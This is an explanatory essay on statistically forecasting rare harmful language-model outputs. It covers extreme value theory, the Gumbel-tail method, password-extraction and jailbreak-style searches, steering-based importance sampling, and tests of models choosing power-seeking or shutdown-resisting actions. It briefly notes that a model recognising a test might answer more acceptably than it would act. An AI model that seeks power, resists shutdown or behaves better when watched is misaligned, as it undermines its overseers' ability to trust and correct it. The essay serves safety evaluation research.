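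In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of the laboratory trial. Forecasters rarely get to check their estimates against a result in this way.

| | Internet group completing the core tasks | AI group completing the core tasks |
|---|---|---|
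| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the AI group was five times the result and well above the top of the result's exact interval, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The virologists knew the most about the work and made the least accurate forecasts, but there were only 17 of them, so this ranking is uncertain. These errors were safe for a worst-case ceiling because the forecasts were too high. But forecasters can't be relied on to err in that direction. Parry and colleagues point out that models' scores on written tests have tended to rise faster than forecasters expected.

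The same forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so the answers are an imperfect measure of what malicious people could do.

Some of this spread probably comes from multiplying several uncertain quantities. If one expert's estimates are ten times higher than another's for both the number of people who would try and the chance that each attempt succeeds, their totals differ by a factor of a hundred even if they agree about uplift. A better trial would reduce only the uncertainty about uplift. An evaluator who uses the median as a worst-case estimate ignores the more worried half of the panel, and the survey doesn't show that they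 are wrong. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, which is lower than the full panel's median, but not dramatically.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasters would respond to a future trial in which 25% of an AI group completed the core tasks, against 5% with the internet alone. The median estimate for that case was 0.7%. The forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would raise the outbreak risk less than fivefold, presumably because laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles to causing an outbreak.

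They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. For 2026, half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. The trial could not justify such close agreement, since one more success in a group of 77 changes the completion rate by 1.3 percentage points.

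## Forecasting the worst query from a small sample

The forecasters who predicted the laboratory trial never had to explain how they got from the evidence to an event nobody had seen, but a statistical forecast of an extreme value must state that step as an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail. In February 2025, a team based mostly at Anthropic used such an assumption to predict the worst result among up to 90,000 queries to a language model from as few as 100 test queries.

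### How much the assumed tail matters

Suppose an evaluator measures a trait such as attackers' skill and finds the level that one case in 100 exceeds, but wants to set the ceiling at the level that one in a million exceeds. If skill follows a normal distribution, the first level is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the second is 4.8, about twice as far. If it follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², the two levels are 10 and 1,000, so the ceiling is a hundred times as high as the measured level. A sample of a few hundred people contains nobody near the higher level, so the evaluator has to assume a distribution to estimate it.

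Extreme value theory narrows down the assumptions. Averages of large samples tend towards a normal distribution, almost whatever the original data look like. Something similar holds for the largest values in a sample, which for most textbook distributions follow one family of curves. *Toward Scalable Risk Analysis for Stochastic Systems Using Extreme Value Theory* (Arsenault, Wang and Chapman, 2022) sets out the result. Take a high level u, and look only at the cases above it. The chance that such a case exceeds u by more than y is approximately

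(1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ).

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale σ sets the units, and the shape parameter γ determines how quickly the tail thins out. When γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The approximation improves as u rises.

The distribution has a finite maximum, called its endpoint, at u − σ/γ if γ is negative, and no maximum otherwise. The table shows how far above u the rarer cases lie, in units of σ, where u is the level that one case in 100 exceeds.

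| Shape γ | One case in a million | One case in a billion | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0 | 9.2 | 16 | None |
| 0.2 | 27 | 121 | None |
| 0.5 | 198 | About 6,300 | None |

The Pareto distribution in the example has a shape of 0.5, and the normal distribution has a shape of zero. A shape of zero alone doesn't show whether a maximum exists, because some distributions with a finite maximum also have a shape of zero, as Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana (2011) point out in *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics*.

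An evaluator has to estimate γ from the few cases above u. Lowering u adds data, but the extra cases are more ordinary and may not follow the formula. If the true γ is near zero and k cases lie above u, the usual estimate has a standard error of about 1/√k. With 100 cases, the 95% interval extends about 0.2 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would then be compatible with the first three rows of the table, in which the one-in-a-million level ranges from 4.2 to 27.

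Larger samples help, but even they may not show whether a distribution has a maximum. Gruisen (2017), in *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory*, simulated samples of 5,000 from a distribution with a known maximum and a shape parameter of −0.20. Two common estimators gave 95% intervals that were entirely negative, correctly indicating a maximum. The third, which corrects for bias, came closest to the true shape, but its interval ran from −0.48 to 0.12, so it could not rule out an unbounded tail.

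### The fastest possible 100 metres

Athletics is a good test of such estimates because the results are public and a new record can prove a limit wrong. In *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006), the econometricians Einmahl and Magnus estimated limits for 28 events. They used the best performances of top athletes to estimate what was possible with the knowledge, equipment and drug rules of the time, rather than extending the trend in world records. A negative shape is a natural assumption for athletics, since nobody can run arbitrarily fast.

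Einmahl has since studied the 100 metres twice more, the second time with far more data. Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, used 25,244 times by 5,618 men and 11,654 times by 2,528 women, all from 1991 to 2023. They converted the times to speeds and ranked them from fastest to slowest. If the theory fits, the top performances fall on a straight line when speed is plotted against rank raised to the power −γ, and extending that line to rank zero gives the limit. The fastest 5% of men's times gave a shape γ of about −0.20 and a limit of 37.72 km/h, or 9.54 seconds. They repeated the calculation with between the fastest 3% and the fastest 7% of times and took the median, 9.56 seconds.

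They included up to five annual bests for each athlete, whereas the earlier studies used one personal best. The top athletes differ from one another, and the same people appear among them repeatedly. Allowing for these differences reduced the variance of the estimate by about 35%.

The table shows how the estimates changed. The 2006 figures come from a press release by Tilburg University. The 2009 figures come from another release, *How Fast Can A Human Run The 100 Meter Sprint?* (2009), about work that Einmahl and Smeets later published as *Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory* (2011). The cautious limits are 95% confidence bounds.

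| Estimate | Men's limit | Men's cautious limit | Women's limit | Women's cautious limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 9.29 s | – | 10.11 s | – |
| 2009 | 9.51 s | 9.21 s | 10.33 s | 9.88 s |
| 2025 | 9.56 s | 9.49 s | 10.34 s | 10.20 s |

Nobody has run faster than any of these limits. Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds, from 2009, is still the men's record, and the women's record of 10.49 dates from 1988. But the first estimate for men allowed almost half a second of improvement on the record at the time, so it was unlikely to be beaten. Between 2006 and 2025 the estimated limit for men moved by 0.27 seconds, more than the record did. Einmahl and He also warn that their central estimate is in effect a 50% bound, which someone could well beat. A worst-case evaluator would therefore want the 95% bound.

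The marathon estimate failed. According to Tilburg University, Einmahl and Magnus found that men could improve the record by at most 49 seconds. The record was then 2:04:55, according to Topend Sports' *Which world athletics record time will be broken next*, so the limit was about 2:04:06. By 2017 the record was 2:02:57. Gruisen repeated the analysis with newer data and found about three minutes of room for improvement. On 26 April 2026, Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London, according to Monash Lens' *Kenya's Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier*, almost three and a half minutes faster than the 2017 record. The record has now fallen by 5 minutes 25 seconds since the first estimate, more than six times the predicted maximum.

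Tilburg University had also called two javelin records unbeatable, at least in theory. The men's record of 98.48 metres, set in 1996, is still the one listed in Track & Field News' *Men's World Records*. The women's record was 71.70 metres, but Gruisen's thesis lists a later best throw of 72.28 metres.

A small sample doesn't explain why the marathon estimate did worse than the one for the 100 metres, because it used more athletes (1,546 men against 970). A more likely reason is that conditions changed after 2006, since the limit estimated then applied to the shoes of the time. Arderiu and de Fondeville (2022) applied extreme value theory to top distance-running performances from 2001 to 2019 and found that new shoe technology had made a marathon record more likely. Extrapolating the trend over time was not reliable either. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Lowering the marathon mark* reports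 that Simon Angus, a Monash University researcher, predicted in 2019 that the first official marathon under two hours would come in 2032.

A limit estimated from today's attacks on a language model applies only to today's methods. A new way of writing prompts can push attacks past that limit, just as a new shoe can let runners beat a limit estimated from past race times.

### Elicitation probability

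In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send popular models billions a day. A behaviour too rare to show up in the tests can still appear in use.

A single answer to a query shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. Jones and colleagues instead measure the query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour when the model's answer is sampled at random. Suppose two models each refuse all 100 test queries, but the most effective query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 for the first model and 1 in a billion for the second. An ordinary test would score them the same, although the first is much closer to failing.

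Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from these probabilities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send each of the n queries once. This risk can be high even if each query has a low elicitation probability. For example, if 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is over 99%.

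### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Probabilities can't exceed 1, which makes them awkward to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.001 has a score of about −1.9, 0.5 has a score of 0.4, and 0.99 has a score of 4.6. The score rises without limit as the probability approaches 1.

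They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and, for each one, note the fraction of test queries that score at least as high. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against the score. Extending the line to a fraction of 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries, and reversing the formula turns that score back into a probability.

The method effectively assumes that the scores have a tail with a shape of zero, in which the chance of exceeding a level falls exponentially as the level rises. Jones and colleagues call it the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that the largest values from such a tail follow. They support it with an analogy, which they offer as intuition rather than proof. When developers train a language model with more computing power, its average prediction error falls along a predictable curve, and picking the best of n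 queries is also a kind of optimisation.

Suppose the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability p of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% have one of at least 0.001. At these thresholds, −log₁₀ p is 4 and 3, so it shrinks by a quarter when the number of queries rises tenfold. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 at 10,000 queries and 1.69 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 10^(−1.69), or about 0.02. Anyone who found that query and sent it 100 times would have about an 87% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

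The same two starting values lead to very different forecasts if the scores have a tail of another shape.

| Number of queries | Worst query if γ = −0.2 | Worst query if γ = 0 (straight line) | Worst query if γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1 million | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 1 billion | 0.013 | 0.29 | Over 0.999 |

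With a shape of −0.2, no query's probability would exceed about 1.5%, whereas with a shape of zero or more, the highest probability approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. Using the straight line therefore rules out a ceiling below 100% before anyone looks at the data. This assumption is cautious, but it may be wrong for a model that doesn't have the information.

Ten scores are far too few to tell these shapes apart. Einmahl and He used more than 1,200 recorded times to estimate the shape for men. The straight line therefore has to be justified another way, and the best available is to check whether its forecasts come true.

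### Nineteen dangerous substances

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each substance, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries meant to draw out one piece of hazardous information. They removed queries that contained the key word of the answer, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. They then tried the queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

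The forecasts used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 further queries. Jones and colleagues could compare each forecast with the truth because they had already generated all the queries. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test set, using only their mean and standard deviation, which is equivalent to assuming that −log p follows a log-normal distribution.

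Jones and colleagues report average errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into multiples. A typical error of 50 means the forecast was about 50 times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, typical error | 47 times | 235 times |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, typical error | 6 times | About 4,500 times |
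| Aggregate risk, typical error | 19 times | 330 times |

The Gumbel-tail method did much better than the baseline on every measure. The baseline's bell curve also has a tail with a shape parameter of zero, so the shape alone doesn't explain the difference. In the baseline, thousands of ordinary queries determine where the tail goes, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the most effective queries. For behaviour frequency, the baseline got worse as the test set grew, presumably because the extra data made it fit the middle of the distribution more closely.

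Forecasts of the worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the typical error was a factor of 47. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of more than 1,000. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. Forecasting one in a billion when the truth is one in a trillion is a large error on a logarithmic scale but makes no practical difference.

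The 34% matters most for a worst-case ceiling, because an evaluator who treated each forecast as an upper limit would have set the limit too low in about one case in three. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate, which is the safer error. The method gives only a single best estimate, like the 9.56 seconds for the 100 metres, with no counterpart to the 9.49. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as a future improvement. Until someone adds them, an evaluator has to choose a safety margin without knowing how often it will be enough.

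Forecasts of the worst-query risk improved with larger test sets. They were typically wrong by a factor of about 100 with 100 queries, and by a factor of about 22 with 1,000. The ten highest scores are the top tenth of 100 queries but the top hundredth of 1,000, so they are more extreme in the larger set. Luck in drawing the test set also contributed to the error. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts of behaviour frequency from many test sets, the typical error fell from a factor of 6 to about 2.4.

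### Measuring the probabilities

Jones and colleagues got these results by choosing one fixed sentence, or one key word within it, as the harmful answer for each substance, and calculating directly from the model's internal probabilities how likely it was to produce those words. This takes only one pass through the model, however small the probability is. But a model can state the same fact in many ways, so the chance of one exact sentence understates the chance of a useful answer. Building a working weapon also takes far more than a one-sentence fact, and the laboratory trial suggested that knowing a procedure is much easier than carrying it out. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the forecasting method than about how dangerous the models were.

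In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 answers per query where harmful answers were very rare. They counted an answer as useful if it contained the key word. The forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were typically within a factor of 1.5. The cases that matter most are those where no test query worked more than half the time but some later query did, and the method gave warning of this in 75% of them.

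However, sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 answers, and a developer could instead send 100,000 different queries once each and see whether any of them worked. Repeated sampling also can't measure very small probabilities. A query that works once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 5% chance of working at least once in 500 samples. Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning unpromising queries early, or using importance sampling, which concentrates on the answers most likely to be harmful. Without a technique like these, the method saves little sampling unless the evaluator can read the probabilities directly from the model.

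### Misaligned actions

The second set of experiments, which had no attacker, tested whether a harmless-looking system prompt might make a model more inclined to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a company gives the language model its product is built on, such as to act as a patient medical assistant. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and put 107 multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question offered one misaligned action and one acceptable one. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned action.

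Forecasts of the highest probability on a question were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. They were too low in 24% of cases, while the baseline was too low in about 90%. The advantage would have been most useful on questions for which no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above 0.5, but it was smaller there, with the forecasts off by 0.14 on average and the baseline by 0.18. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

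They caution that the questions were synthetic and few, and that a model's choice between two written options may not match its behaviour in an open-ended task. A model that recognises a test might also choose a more acceptable answer than it would act on. But the statistical assumptions are more plausible here than in the misuse experiments, because companies writing system prompts are not trying to make the model misbehave and so have no reason to move towards the worst part of the distribution.

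### Attackers who adapt

All the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This held in the experiments because Jones and colleagues shuffled one large collection of queries and split it into test queries and later queries. They describe the simulated attackers as non-adaptive, meaning that the attackers don't learn from the replies to their queries. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model and that ordinary users may start to use it in new ways.

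In the example, adaptation could make the ceiling too low by a factor of about 50. If an attacker learned from failures until an average attempt was as good as the best of 1,000 original queries, 1,000 such attempts would be equivalent to about a million original queries. An evaluator who allowed for 1,000 queries would expect a worst case of 0.001, but with the same number of attempts the attacker would reach about 0.05 on the straight line.

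The forecasts also reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, partly because checking them at the scale of real use would have required millions or billions of queries. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions, since the line needs to run only slightly further on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice the longest distance they tested. In the example, the forecasts for the three shapes differ by a factor of about 20 at 100,000 queries, and at a billion they range from about 1% to near certainty. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be too high and that the error grew with distance. Overestimating is safer than underestimating when setting a ceiling, but nobody knows whether the forecasts would still be too high at larger scales.

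Monitoring a model after release would ease both problems. The developer could track the highest elicitation probability among real queries and update the forecast as users and attackers change their behaviour. This works only if the developer can see the queries, which rules out open-weight models such as gpt-oss.

### Searching for failures directly

Evaluators can also search for the worst query. They can use an algorithm that keeps changing a prompt until the model misbehaves, or train the model to misbehave, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Jones and colleagues see two problems with relying on such searches. A search may find failures too rare to ever come up in practice, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. It may also miss failures, because the evaluators searched among the wrong kinds of prompt or the algorithm got stuck on a mediocre one.

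The objection about rare failures is convincing for ordinary use. If a model misbehaves only in response to a particular string of meaningless characters, a million people asking for help with their tax returns will never trigger it. But an adversary who runs the same search will find that string, however rarely it would come up by chance, and Jones and colleagues themselves accept that adversaries adapt. For misuse, the search may be a better model of the attacker than a random sample is.

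Their point about missed failures also applies when there is an adversary. An unsuccessful search supports the relative bound from the first section, that nobody who searches less well will find a failure, even though it doesn't show that no failure exists. A forecast from random queries doesn't support that bound, because an attacker who searches even moderately well isn't drawing queries from the distribution that the evaluator sampled.

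Jones and colleagues argue that developers would decide better by weighing forecasts and searches together, since each depends on different assumptions about what lies outside the test. They also used their forecasts to decide whether an evaluator with a fixed budget should search with many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by an expensive one. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. If a search finds a query that works more often than the forecast allowed for, the forecast is too low a ceiling for anyone able to run the same search.

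## Rare kinds of input that the sample does not contain

A forecast from the ten highest test scores can miss the worst query even if later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Suppose one query in a hundred million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, start from this example and work out how such queries affect the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues.

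The 3/n rule from the first section still holds here, but it doesn't rule out a large number of dangerous prompts once a model is widely used. A tester who finds no dangerous prompts in a sample of a million can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in a million prompts are dangerous, which could still mean almost 30,000 of them in ten billion uses.

If a dangerous kind makes up a share ε of all prompts, the chance that M test prompts miss it and N later prompts include it is

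(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

The table applies this to a million test prompts and ten billion uses.

| Share of the dangerous kind | Test contains none | Use contains at least one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | Almost 100% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | Almost 100% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | Almost 100% | 1% | 1% |

A larger test helps only if it is enormous. If one prompt in 100 million is of the dangerous kind, testers would need about 300 million prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one. A test that size would contain only about three on average, so most of the ten highest scores would probably still come from ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum find that the forecast can swing widely when the test contains only a few rare prompts. The line usually describes the dangerous prompts only when the test contains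 many more than ten of them, which in this example would take well over a billion prompts.

### Noise, curvature and missing kinds

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error in forecasting the worst of N later queries into three main parts:

forecast − actual highest score = T + C − G.

T is noise, C comes from curvature of the tail, and G comes from kinds of input that the test set lacks. The remainder is usually small but can be as large as the noise for Pareto tails and tails with a maximum.

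| Source of error | Direction |
|---|---|
| Noise (T) | Either way, but too high on average with the usual settings |
| Curvature (C) | Too high if the tail is thinner than exponential, too low if it is heavier |
| Missing kinds (G) | Too low |

The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and it tends to push the forecast up. This happens because the method plots the highest of M test scores as if a fraction 1/(M + 1) of queries would exceed it. That fraction is right on average, but on the plot's logarithmic scale, the top score is on average rarer than its plotted position implies. The fitted line therefore climbs too fast.

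If the tail is exactly exponential and there are a hundred times as many later queries as test queries, the forecast is too high on average. It equals the highest score expected if there were 4.6 times as many later queries. The error grows as the forecast extrapolates further, which may be why Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so over longer extrapolations.

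Schwarzer and Niekum advise evaluators against relying on this as a safety margin, because its size depends on the tail, the number of scores used and how far the forecast extrapolates. They suggest making the forecast accurate first and then deliberately adding a margin.

G is the gap between the highest score among the rare prompts and the highest among the ordinary ones, or zero if the ordinary prompts score higher. A curve fitted only to results from ordinary prompts cannot estimate G. Suppose two models behave identically on ordinary prompts, with a highest elicitation probability of 0.001 in the test. On rare prompts, one model has a probability of 0.002 and the other 0.9. A test with only ordinary prompts produces the same data for both models, so any formula gives them the same forecast.

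The generalised Pareto distribution, the more flexible curve from extreme value theory, can follow a heavier tail and so reduce the curvature error, but it can't account for a kind of input missing from the sample. Correcting the forecast for its average past error doesn't solve the problem either, because the correction is the same whether or not a test set missed something, and however bad the missing prompts were.

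### Toxic prompts from real users

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on English prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The risk score was the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven unmodified models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

For all eleven models, the typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low for at least some numbers of later prompts. At the number of later prompts where each model's forecast was least accurate, the actual worst probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. The smallest and largest factors were both for Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters respectively.

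In one example with the smallest Qwen3 model, Schwarzer and Niekum used 250 test prompts to forecast the probability for the worst of 2,050 others. The actual probability was about 60 times the forecast (1.8 orders of magnitude higher). They chose this example to illustrate a large error, and it was the ninth largest underestimate among 40 sets of prompts.

These results give reason to distrust small tests, but they are weaker evidence of how far off a large test would be. Ten scores are almost a quarter of a 44-prompt test, so the line describes fairly ordinary prompts as well as the tail. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 prompts. A heavy tail can also produce the same shortfall as a missing kind of prompt, and the eleven-model test doesn't distinguish between the two.

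In other measurements on WildChat, by contrast, forecasts of four risk scores, including reply length and text toxicity, were too high on average with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 later ones. For one of the four, which was similar to the offensive-word score, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that some scores approach a ceiling that the test doesn't reach, so the line overshoots that ceiling. Their further checks didn't confirm this. An evaluator who sees only the test scores therefore can't assume that the error is in the safe direction.

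### Training the model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They randomly split a large set of prompts into a small part, which represents the test, and a large part, which represents later use. They forecast the highest scores in the large part from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. Then they split the prompts again and repeat.

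A model could also become more predictable by behaving worse. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. In their main method, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score. They also penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

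They tested the method in two main settings. In the first, a language model is told to keep a password secret, and users try to extract it. Strong attacks, which an algorithm had optimised against the model, made up 0.32% of the prompts. With 44 test prompts and 891 later ones, the formula above gives about an 82% chance that the test contains none of these attacks and later use contains at least one.

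The new training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords kept out of training, which means the forecast was nearly eight times closer on a logarithmic scale. Training the model directly to leak less, correcting the forecast afterwards, or doing both reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. The new method and direct training both lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the new method's advantage was a more accurate forecast rather than greater safety.

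The second setting was a simulated grid in which an agent has to reach a goal. About 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. Training for predictability reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for a higher reward reduced it by a factor of 15. When the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards, the factors rose to 52 for predictability training and 26 for ordinary training.

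The gains were smaller and harder to get on real prompts. In the first WildChat runs, the penalty on changes to the model applied to the wrong part of its output, and the models' replies collapsed, many into strings of asterisks. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. The forecast that had been 1.8 orders of magnitude too low was now off by less than 0.3 orders of magnitude.

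None of this helps with a kind of input that is missing from both the sample and the training prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum put the rare kinds into their two main settings themselves, and the new passwords and layouts they tested were all of kinds they had trained on. A developer who knows a dangerous kind well enough to supply examples could also test for it directly. The method is more useful for someone who has one large collection of prompts and needs many later forecasts from small samples.

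A model may also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first word or word fragment of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version leaked it in none. They trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters, so how well the method works on the largest models is unknown. Anyone who trains an open-weight model further could also change the shape of its tail again.

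### Rare answers to a single prompt

A prompt in the test set can still look safe because the model rarely gives a harmful answer to it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their refusals. They first took one "greedy" answer to each request, where the model always picks the most likely next word. Then they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had another model judge which were harmful.

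| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if a model never did anything wrong. The judge is probably more accurate than that, because the figure for Olmo-3-7B is low. If its false alarm rate was the same for every model, false alarms could explain at most about 18 percentage points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. Even a judge accurate enough for ordinary tests can distort estimates of very rare events.

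Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. A search for a successful attack can show that a failure is possible, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that it doesn't show how often the model fails. Importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues had suggested as a future improvement, estimates that frequency with less compute. The evaluator draws answers from a version of the model that is more likely to give harmful ones, then weights each answer to correct for the difference between the two versions.

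Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. With k answers from the unsafe version, the estimated probability of harm is

(1/k) × the sum over all k answers of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.2. Each appearance then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. If the answer appears 100 times in 500 samples from the unsafe version, the estimated probability for the original model is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001.

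Five hundred samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answer at all.

Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes. They get the pattern by subtracting the average activity on safe examples from the average on unsafe ones. Stronger steering makes the model give harmful answers more often, but if it is too strong, those answers no longer resemble the ones the original model would give. To keep the answers similar, they can blend the two versions' probabilities or let the unsafe version write only the first few words. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

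The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. Angell and colleagues' method can also count any answer that the judge classifies as harmful, however the model phrases it, whereas the main experiments by Jones and colleagues calculated only the chance of one fixed harmful sentence or key word.

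### What importance sampling still misses

A sample can also miss rare kinds of answers. Suppose the original model also gives a second kind of harmful answer with probability 0.0001, but the unsafe version gives it only once in 100,000 samples. A run of 500 samples from the unsafe version has a 99.5% chance of missing the second kind, so the estimate will usually be about half the true total. In the remaining runs, a single appearance has a weight of 10 and adds 0.02 to the estimate, making it about a hundred times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but an evaluator who does one run will probably get a figure that is too low. Blending the two models reduces this problem because the unsafe version then keeps some of the original's behavior.

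A good estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. An attacker who tries a few phrasings can therefore do far better than an estimate for the original wording suggests.

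Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But this was an easy test. Their description suggests that they split the individual rewordings at random. If so, almost every original request had versions in both groups, and the 70% contained new phrasings but hardly any new kinds of request.

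Steering needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. Schwarzer and Niekum also worry that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures. Harmful text can be contained in a closed test, but an agent with network access might do real damage during the evaluation.

### Estimating what is still unseen

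Testers can't list the kinds of failure they haven't encountered, but they can estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the standard method to a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who reported on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Ecologists use the same method to estimate unseen species. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation is of an unseen kind is

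number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations.

Suppose testers record 1,000 failures and sort them into kinds, and 40 of the kinds appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is 40/1,000, or 4%. If every kind had appeared many times, the estimate would be zero.

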